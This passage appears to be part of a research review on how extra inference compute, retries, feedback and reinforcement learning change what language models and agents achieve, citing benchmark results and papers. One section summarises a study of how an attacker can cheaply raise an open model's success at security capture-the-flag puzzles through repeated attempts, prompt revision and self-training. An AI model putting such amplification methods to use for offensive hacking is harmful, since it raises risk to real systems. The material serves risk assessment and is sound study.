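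Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without test results, the models solved 68.2% of tasks on average in a single attempt. Revising that attempt four times in succession brought the average to 69.3%, while having each model choose among five of its own independent attempts brought it to 72.3%. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse after revising than in a single attempt.

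When the researchers supplied test results, revision solved more tasks than repeated independent attempts. One attempt solved 67.6% of tasks, five independent attempts solved 82.0%, and five attempts with feedback solved 87.1%. All three models did better with feedback than with repetition, by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having several tries and a test to recognise success, but attempts with feedback solved more than a quarter of the tasks that repetition left unsolved. The tests that guided the revisions also determined the final score, so the result applies to users who can check exactly what they want to achieve.

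A theoretical result in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) suggests that building on earlier attempts helps most on hard problems. The paper's method for doing this beats independent attempts only on hard problems and performs the same on easier ones.

### Retrying a step instead of the whole task

When a long task fails, the user can also choose how far back to go. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model completes each correctly with probability 0.9, and one wrong step ruins the result. A single run succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Two full runs give a 58% chance that at least one succeeds. If the user can check each step and retry it once if it fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 90% of the time.

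Retrying steps also uses less compute, not counting the checks. It takes at most 11 step attempts on average, because only one step in ten needs a second try. Two full runs take an average of about 16.5 step attempts, even if the user skips the second whenever the first succeeds. Matching the 90% success rate by repeating the whole task would take up to six runs.

| Task | One run | Two full runs | Up to two tries per step |
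|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 90% each | 35% | 58% | 90% |
| 100 steps at 90% each | 0.003% | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100 steps at 99% each | 37% | 60% | 99% |

If training raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99%, the model would complete a ten-step task 90% of the time in one run, making retries almost unnecessary. On a hundred-step task, the same model would still fail nearly two-thirds of the time, and retrying steps would remove almost all of those failures. A model can therefore be well optimised for every step and still gain a great deal from external retries on longer tasks.

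This calculation assumes that the checks are reliable. If the check detects only half of the failed steps, two tries per step complete the ten-step task 57% of the time, which is no better than two full runs with a reliable check at the end. The calculation also assumes that the model can complete every step. If nine steps always succeed and one always fails, the average success rate per step is still 90%, but no number of retries will complete the task. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that a single step on which a model was consistently wrong blocked success even with majority voting.

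The chance of success also varies from step to step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models over 23,392 runs on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If its chance of success were the same at every step, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22%. The paper's explanation is that an agent, meaning a model working through a scaffold, tends to persist in an error after making one. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same calculation would predict about 34%, so the formula can underestimate success as well as overestimate it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which uses the same formula as a starting point, notes that models may correct their own mistakes during a task.

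If an early mistake goes unnoticed, repeating the step where the problem appears won't help. Someone has to find the first wrong step, which gets harder as the record grows. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of records, though frontier models generally lost less accuracy than smaller open ones.

Dividing a task into small pieces makes checking easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split its task into the smallest possible parts and corrected errors along the way. It treated a badly formatted answer as a sign that the reasoning behind it may also be wrong. Many real projects are harder to divide, and some of their steps, such as choosing a promising line of research, can't be checked quickly.

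### Five ways to spend $36

Computer security suits feedback loops unusually well because an attacker can often see immediately whether an attempt has worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small compute budget. They ruled out expert help and stronger models because either would have made the source of any improvement unclear.

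Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model. They tested it on three sets of security-competition puzzles, in which the agent proves it has succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. The first set, InterCode CTF, comes from a contest for high-school students. After removing ten puzzles that could not be solved, they used 54 for development and 36 for testing. The other two sets were NYU CTF, with 200 puzzles, and Cybench, with 40.

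The researchers compared five ways to spend compute. Three apply while the agent works on a puzzle: more attempts, more rounds of action within an attempt, and prompts that the model revises after reading about its failures. The other two apply beforehand. In self-training, the attacker trains the model further on the model's own successful attempts. This changes its parameters, so it goes beyond inference scaling. In workflow revision, the model redesigns its scaffold using results on the development puzzles.

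With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on average. A budget of 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, raised the best result by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a success rate of at least 81%, or about eight more puzzles solved. Wei and colleagues put the cost at under $36 for the whole test set, which is less than a dollar per puzzle.

That budget paid for up to 33 plain repetitions or 15 attempts with revised prompts. Wei and colleagues found prompt revision the most effective of the five methods. Their appendix shows how small its lead over repetition was after the same number of attempts:

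| Attempts per puzzle | Unsolved with repetition (of 36) | Unsolved with revised prompts (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The first attempt came before any revision, so the difference of about one puzzle in the first row is due to chance. That difference is larger than revision's lead at any later point. The study therefore gives strong evidence that several attempts that each use little compute help this agent, but only weak evidence that revising the prompt helps more than repeating it. Wei and colleagues also credit revision with nearly eliminating failures from wrongly formatted output, but plain repetition nearly eliminated them too.

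Performance improved with more rounds within a single attempt until about 40, then levelled off. Some runs had got stuck. In one, the agent gave the same output from the fifth round until it reached its limit of 60.

Self-training used only 33 successful attempts. After five passes through them, the model outperformed the original on the test puzzles at every number of attempts shown. After ten passes, it scored higher on a single attempt at the development puzzles but did worse when allowed many attempts, because its solutions had become less varied. The size of the benefit is doubtful, however, because the average number of failures per run in the appendix is slightly higher after self-training than before.

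### When a failure can't be undone

Wei and colleagues distinguish stateful from non-stateful settings. In a stateful setting, a failed attempt has lasting effects, as when a service locks an account after several wrong passwords. A non-stateful setting can be reset, or the user has as many identical copies as they need, as with a file on the attacker's own computer. McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently in their AISI study, for tasks whose workspace persists during a run, even though the evaluator can restore it and start again.

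The gain of more than 40% depends on the attacker being able to reset the environment. For stateful settings, Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker gets only one attempt, which rules out repetition and prompt revision between attempts. The attacker can still allow more rounds within the attempt or improve the agent beforehand, but these methods achieved less for the same compute. Self-training took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours. Two rounds of workflow revision reduced the average number of unsolved puzzles from 16.2 to 13.2, an improvement of about eight percentage points.

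Many real settings fall between one attempt and unlimited attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the opportunity for good with probability d. Someone who keeps trying for as long as possible eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of success and failures have no lasting consequences, retrying will eventually succeed. If one failure in ten ends the opportunity, the chance of eventual success drops to 53%, and if half of failures do, to 18%. Improving the first attempt then matters more than being able to make many attempts.

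An attacker may also be able to copy a stateful target and practise on the copy, where a failed attempt uses up only compute. Wei and colleagues include this possibility in their threat model. The attacker can run any number of loops on the copy, but the result carries over to the original only if the two behave alike.

### From a 2024 model to current ones

*The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's summary for general readers, describes the capabilities an attacker can reach through such changes as a bubble around the model. The size of that bubble for current models is hard to infer from the experiment, because it used one mid-sized model that developers had not trained heavily for this kind of work, and its main comparison used 36 puzzles written for school students. The confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. Extra attempts also helped on the harder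 sets, but from a very low starting point, since an average run solved only about 3 of Cybench's 40 puzzles and 6 of NYU CTF's 200.

Results from 2026 support the general finding for stronger models. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, revision beat repetition by five percentage points. This is better evidence for feedback than the puzzle study, although the experiment measured general computer work. In security, *CyberEvolver* (2026) compared an agent that revises itself during use with 16 independent attempts on a similar budget. Both stopped as soon as they solved a challenge. In some comparisons, the self-revising agent solved more challenges with fewer tokens in total because it could reuse what it had learned.

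*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave agents a second chance at finding and fixing flaws in real open-source software. After a failed run, the agent started afresh with a summary of what it had done and an explanation of why it had failed. The aim was to break repetitive cycles while keeping the lessons of the failure. Success rates rose from 34.1% to 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of each increase probably came from simply having a second attempt, rather than from the feedback.

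Revising the scaffold has given less consistent results. When Wang and colleagues let models redesign their scaffolds on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and then tested them on others, average success stayed at 63.2%. They suggest that developers may already have optimised the models for such tasks, or that a basic scaffold is enough for most tasks the models can solve. On 25 unfamiliar games from ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out the rules themselves, redesigning the scaffold during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. There may now be no room left for improvement on these games, since Wang and colleagues report that another scaffold has achieved perfect scores on them with the newer Claude Opus 5.

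Users can also combine feedback with fresh starts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including proofs, chip programming and security work. Ten separate teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Collaboration raised each team's average result, and running ten teams meant that one team's bad start didn't ruin the overall result.

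## What training has already absorbed

Reinforcement learning, like repeated attempts at inference time, uses many tries at a task and a verifier that picks out the successes. Training then changes the model so that its next attempt is more likely to succeed. A user who once needed ten attempts may now need only one. The developer spends compute on that improvement once, in training, instead of users spending it on every task.

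### From many attempts to one

Most of the research concerns tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, often 8 or 16. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely.

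When a share p of the attempts in a group succeeds, each success scores √((1 − p)/p) and each failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)). With four successes in sixteen attempts, the scores are 1.73 and −0.58. A single success in sixteen scores 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes especially strongly.

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A group of sixteen attempts includes at least one success 28% of the time when p = 0.02, but less than 2% of the time when p = 0.001. In this kind of training, the model therefore learns mainly from tasks where a user's repeated attempts would also have worked.

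Suppose a model has probability p = 0.3 of succeeding on each attempt at a task, so ten independent attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises p to 0.95, one attempt does almost as well as ten did before. Nine more attempts then add only 5 percentage points, compared with 67 before training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning turned occasional correct answers into the most probable ones in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model. The study selected 29 school-level problems for which the model's most probable answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model already solved these problems in 23.5% of random attempts, and it solved each one at least once within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training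 also improved reasoning modestly.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and typically made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained model usually did worse than the original at some numbers of attempts. This implies that training lowered the success rate on some tasks, since otherwise the trained model would have done at least as well at any number of attempts.

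The trained models did better than the original models with a single attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the original model has a 30% chance of success on every task. The trained model is Model A from the earlier example, which succeeds 95% of the time on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest.

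| Attempts per task | Original model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76% |
| 2 | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 67 points before training and only 4 after it. Much of the gain disappears because a single attempt now achieves most of what ten did. But the trained model can no longer solve a fifth of the tasks, and the original model would nearly always have solved those within ten attempts. A small gain from repeated attempts can therefore mean that training has made the first attempt more likely to succeed, or that it has left the model unable to solve some tasks. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the trained model with the original over a large number of attempts.

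Yue and colleagues made such a comparison as training progressed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 similar ones it had not trained on. Each gain in this table is the model's score with 256 attempts minus its score with one.

| Training steps | Trained problems: 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Gain | New problems: 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Gain |
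|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 57.3 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 40.2 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 31.7 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 21.8 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 |

On the problems used in training, the gain from repetition fell by 35.5 points. Of these, 32.6 came from better single attempts and 2.9 from a lower success rate at 256 attempts. On the new problems, the gain fell by 23.3 points, 5.2 of them from a lower success rate at 256 attempts. Training therefore absorbed much of the benefit of repetition, and more of it on the problems it used than on similar ones. But even at the end of training, 256 attempts solved more than twice as many new problems as one attempt did.

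The later training also made the model worse for anyone able to make many attempts. Between steps 150 and 450, its score on new problems rose 3.2 points with one attempt but fell 4.4 points with 256.

The trained models rarely solved a problem that the originals could not. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had not, but failed four that the original had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't teach them new ways to reason. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, increased the share of problems solved at every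 number of attempts tested.

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model guessed at random 1,024 times, there would be a 64% chance that at least one guess was right, so a high pass@k doesn't necessarily show that a model can solve the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

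Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller model judge the reasoning in each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the original caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When only solutions with sound reasoning counted, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, where the original needed only a few tries, and it had no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva differed too much from the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

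Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of attempts use sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. Then about 66% of the rewarded attempts contain sound reasoning, so training that makes rewarded attempts more likely also makes sound reasoning more likely. The argument fails on problems where a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, a possibility they acknowledge.

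Yue and colleagues had tried to rule out luck. They read the original model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, which left 18, and the curves looked much the same. These checks cover few problems, and Wen and colleagues used a fairly small model as judge, so neither study establishes how often the original models were right by luck.

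Programming is better evidence, since a wrong program rarely passes a thorough set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. Wen and colleagues cite one exception, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose trained models kept a lead over the originals on recent programming problems even with many attempts. For misuse, unsound reasoning also matters little if the user can test the result, because an attacker can use a working program however the model arrived at it.

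### Longer and broader training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues was that the models they tested had trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. NVIDIA researchers used a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training on about 136,000 mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following tasks, which took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and the researchers periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that learning could continue. Single-attempt success rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

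Higher accuracy on single attempts doesn't show whether the model can solve anything new. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash* by giving the model up to 16,384 attempts at each question, before and after ProRL. Several of them had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down its results. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the original model never did and failed on 175 that the original had solved.

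The effect varied greatly between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the original model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training had absorbed nearly all of the benefit of repeated attempts on this puzzle without reducing the share of questions the model could eventually solve. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts the original solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. On a few other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

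Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it within the limit. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they compared, although the difference was small for the larger ones. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23. Wu and colleagues also warn that with so many attempts, even occasional verifier errors can affect the count.

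The gain from extra attempts also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems in two ways, using reinforcement learning or worked solutions. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, scoring 41% against 36%. With 256 attempts, it reached only 55%, below the original model's 63%, while the model trained on worked solutions reached 67%. The extra attempts therefore added 14 points for the first model and 31 for the second, although their single-attempt scores were similar.

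Rewarding correct solutions can still cause a model to lose some of them. In *BroRL*, a successor to ProRL, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the small number of attempts in each training group. A correct solution that doesn't appear in the group receives no reward and can lose probability to the solutions that do. If a solution has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, a group of 16 misses it 85% of the time, while a group of 512 misses it less than 1% of the time. The mathematical argument covers a single, simplified training step. In simulations, no correct solution lost probability when the groups were very large.

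Liu and colleagues then took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. More training with groups of 16 raised its mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08, before it slipped slightly. Groups of 512 raised it to 63.03 after 174 hours on 64 high-end chips. The improvement suggests that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from how researchers run it. But the gain was small for the compute used, so continued training doesn't necessarily absorb all the benefit of repetition.

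### The dispute in 2026

A language model can in principle produce any text, because it gives every possible next token a nonzero probability. The claim that every correct solution was already in the original model is therefore almost trivially true unless it specifies a limit on the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues point out that training can make a solution accessible in practice by raising its probability from negligible to noticeable.

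Long tasks can make that change very large. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on problems it can already solve makes its individual steps more reliable, which lets it solve longer problems. If a task has twenty steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it completes the task 12% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a task that it couldn't complete before on any realistic budget. Because it still fails most of the time, repetition is now worthwhile, and ten attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success.

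*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found evidence for both sides. The model learned to solve some problems that it initially could not solve in 256 attempts, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model is learning to solve new problems. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the original model's level. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend what a model can solve. It attributes the limits of standard training to the lack of signal from problems the model always fails.

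Developers can also explicitly train models to succeed over many attempts. Raising p slightly on a task raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 10, that factor is 8.3 at p = 0.02 and 0.02 at p = 0.5. Training that maximised pass@10 would therefore give about 400 times as much weight to a small improvement on the harder task, whereas training that maximised pass@1 would weight both equally. *AGPO* (2026) similarly aims to improve single attempts while preserving pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method to preserve performance on tasks where the model sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives another, which are also the tasks where repeated attempts help most. If such methods spread, newer models could do better in single attempts and still gain a lot from repetition.

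A survey from February 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's successes more frequent on tasks where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This fits the experiments better than the view that reinforcement learning always does one or the other. However, the experiments mostly used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on short problems with a single checkable answer. Frontier developers train much larger models, often on long tasks with tools. They seldom release the models from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison at the frontier.

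### Training a model to use more compute

Reinforcement learning also changes how much compute a model can use productively in one attempt. AceReason-Nemotron first trained a model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, then raised the limit to 16,000. Within 500 training steps, the model's average answer grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500 and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off.

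In October 2025, Ord estimated how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from such longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it had been trained from. Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, he plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and fitted a trend line. He used the line to estimate what the newer model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. He attributed the difference between that score and the older model's to better use of the same number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

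| Benchmark | Better use of the same tokens | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model. Epoch AI's researchers credited training with about half of the overall improvement, because the reasoning model scored better even with its reasoning mode switched off. Ord later objected that its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's, so extra tokens also produced part of the improvement credited to training.

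The 28 points from longer reasoning still depend on training, because the older model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens well. If it would have gained only 5 points from them, an analyst who gave it the longer budget first and then added the training would credit 5 of the 34 points to longer reasoning and 29 to training. Ord's figures are best read as showing how much of the improvement disappears when the model has to answer briefly. They come from one pair of models, both now old, and the result would change if he was wrong about which model Anthropic started from.

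Still, they show that training has absorbed external scaling in two ways. Training can improve a model's answers at the same length, in which case the developer uses the extra compute once and every later user benefits. It can also teach the model to search and check its work during a longer answer, which uses extra tokens each time. That compute has moved from the user's outer loop into default use, so external repetition may add less, even though the model uses as much compute as the loop once did.

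Ord gave both models the same questions, so his result doesn't depend on the newer model attempting larger tasks. Redwood Research pointed out that larger tasks complicate any argument based on the general rise in token use. In Redwood's account, a model's costs at first grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, as a human's would, but start to rise much faster near the limit of the model's ability. Better training extends the range over which costs stay proportional.

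Redwood suspected that this explained most of the progress in 2025, but illustrated the idea with invented data. The closest real data come from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR's cost curves show what a model had achieved when evaluators cut off its run early, but a model told it had a small budget might have worked differently. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the rise in token use reflects larger tasks.

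### What remains for the user

How training changes the value of repeated attempts depends on the model's success rate on the task before and after training. Here are four hypothetical tasks, with the gain from making ten independent attempts instead of one.

| Task | Success rate before and after training | Gain from ten attempts, before | Gain from ten attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well within the trained range | 30% → 95% | 67 points | 5 points |
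| Harder, but sometimes solved in training | 2% → 30% | 16 points | 67 points |
| Long task whose steps became reliable | 0.0001% → 12% | almost 0 | 60 points |
| Solution that training made rarer | 2% → 0.1% | 16 points | 1 point |

Repeated attempts should add little on tasks well within the range a developer has trained on, because a single attempt already succeeds most of the time. Near the edge of that range, training may have raised a task's success rate to the level where repeated attempts help most, or it may have made a rare solution even less likely. As with Models A and B, results from single attempts are a poor guide to which has happened.

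## What larger budgets still add for recent frontier models

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model to find out how training changes how much extra compute helps, but they can give the finished model a much larger budget than usual and measure how much it improves. McFadyen and colleagues did this with twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The larger budget added more than ten percentage points on some tests and almost nothing on others.

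### Twelve models and seven tests

The main experiment covered six models, three successive versions each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They worked on 86 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 from FrontierMath, 100 from the hard subset of HealthBench, and 100 non-multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two AISI security tests. In the first, ten models, including four from the main experiment, attempted 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, the type of security exercise Wei and colleagues used. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

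In the main experiment, each model made five runs at every task with feedback and five without. In runs with feedback, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, it reported the points instead. In runs without feedback, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The security tests always used feedback.

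Each run had a budget of 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The budget was 50 million on the security puzzles and 100 million on The Last Ones. In the main experiment, the scaffold summarised older work whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers.

A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model wasn't told that it was correct. The results without feedback are therefore an upper limit for a user who can't tell which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. In a small pilot, using a model to pick the best submission recovered much of that loss on some tests.

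### Gains beyond the usual budget

For each test in the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the budget typical of public evaluations with success at their own, larger budget. The table gives the average gain across models, with the reported margins. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Budget raised from | to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
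|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets seem to add very little on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but for different reasons. The Terminal-Bench budget grew by only about a third, and success rose almost as steeply over that range as on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and success barely changed. The HealthBench curve is even flatter, with 625 times the usual budget adding a third of a point.

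The two large gains are also the least certain. The study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems per model. The problems are public, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have been trained on some of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the usual limit of 64,000 tokens covers only output tokens, while the study's budgets also include input tokens, so the true starting point is somewhat higher and the gain somewhat smaller.

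McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score rises by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, so the last doubling of the budget must add at least 0.3 points. This threshold is easy to meet. Each model made 355 runs at the security puzzles, so two extra successes in the last doubling are enough. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model and condition, one is enough.

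By this rule, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the security puzzles were still improving when the budget ran out. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got as far as it could, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probably had little room to improve because it was already completing most of the steps.

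The scaffold can also cause a plateau. On SWE-Bench Pro, it stopped more than 90% of the unsolved runs because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. Few runs used up 30 million tokens, so the larger limit could hardly have helped. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, 39% of the unsuccessful runs with feedback used up the whole budget. McFadyen and colleagues describe their method as deliberately simple and their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve.

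### A gain of 25% or almost none

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article for general readers about the same research, reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper, however, reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The results are compatible because they measure gains from different starting budgets. Public evaluations limit Terminal-Bench runs to between ten minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro runs to between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits equal about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The paper measures gains from the top of each range, while the article measures them from near the bottom.

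The article's percentages are probably relative increases, not percentage points. It reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, and a gain of 22 percentage points would be nearly twice the paper's average for that benchmark. Models solved about 66% of Terminal-Bench tasks with ten million tokens, so a relative increase of 25% would mean they solved about 53% with one million.

For Terminal-Bench, the lower starting point is closer to ordinary practice, because half of the tasks have a time limit of 15 minutes or less and only the longest come near 7.3 million tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro, the right starting point depends on which public evaluation a user's product resembles. A larger budget may add a lot if the product stops after 50 turns, but doubling the budget again will add almost nothing if it allows 250.

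The paper's baselines also include the benefit of resubmitting answers, which default use doesn't have. Public evaluations of these tests that report a submission limit allow only one per run. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the model could resubmit from the start, and any success within the usual token budget counts towards the baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro, models were correct about 53% of the time on their first submission and about 67% after resubmitting, a gain of about 14 points. Nearly all of that gain comes within the usual token budget.

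### Resubmission, feedback and fresh starts

Resubmission raised success on all five tests, by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 each on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models made 90% of that gain within three or four submissions.

Correctness feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Models answered about 24% of the questions correctly at first, and resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback, compared with 9.3 without it. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended with the model repeating itself. Feedback indicated when the model's preferred answer was wrong, which gave it a reason to look for another. Reaching 90% of the gain with feedback took 13 submissions.

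Few people could obtain those 25 points in practice, because someone who can tell whether an answer to an expert-level question is correct usually has the answer already. Some of the gain may also come from elimination, since repeated guessing will eventually find the right answer if only a few are plausible, even when the question isn't multiple choice. Feedback on correctness is more realistic for software and security work, where a program can often check the result. But on SWE-Bench Pro, feedback increased the gain only from 12.7 to 16.0 points, and on the other three tests it had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

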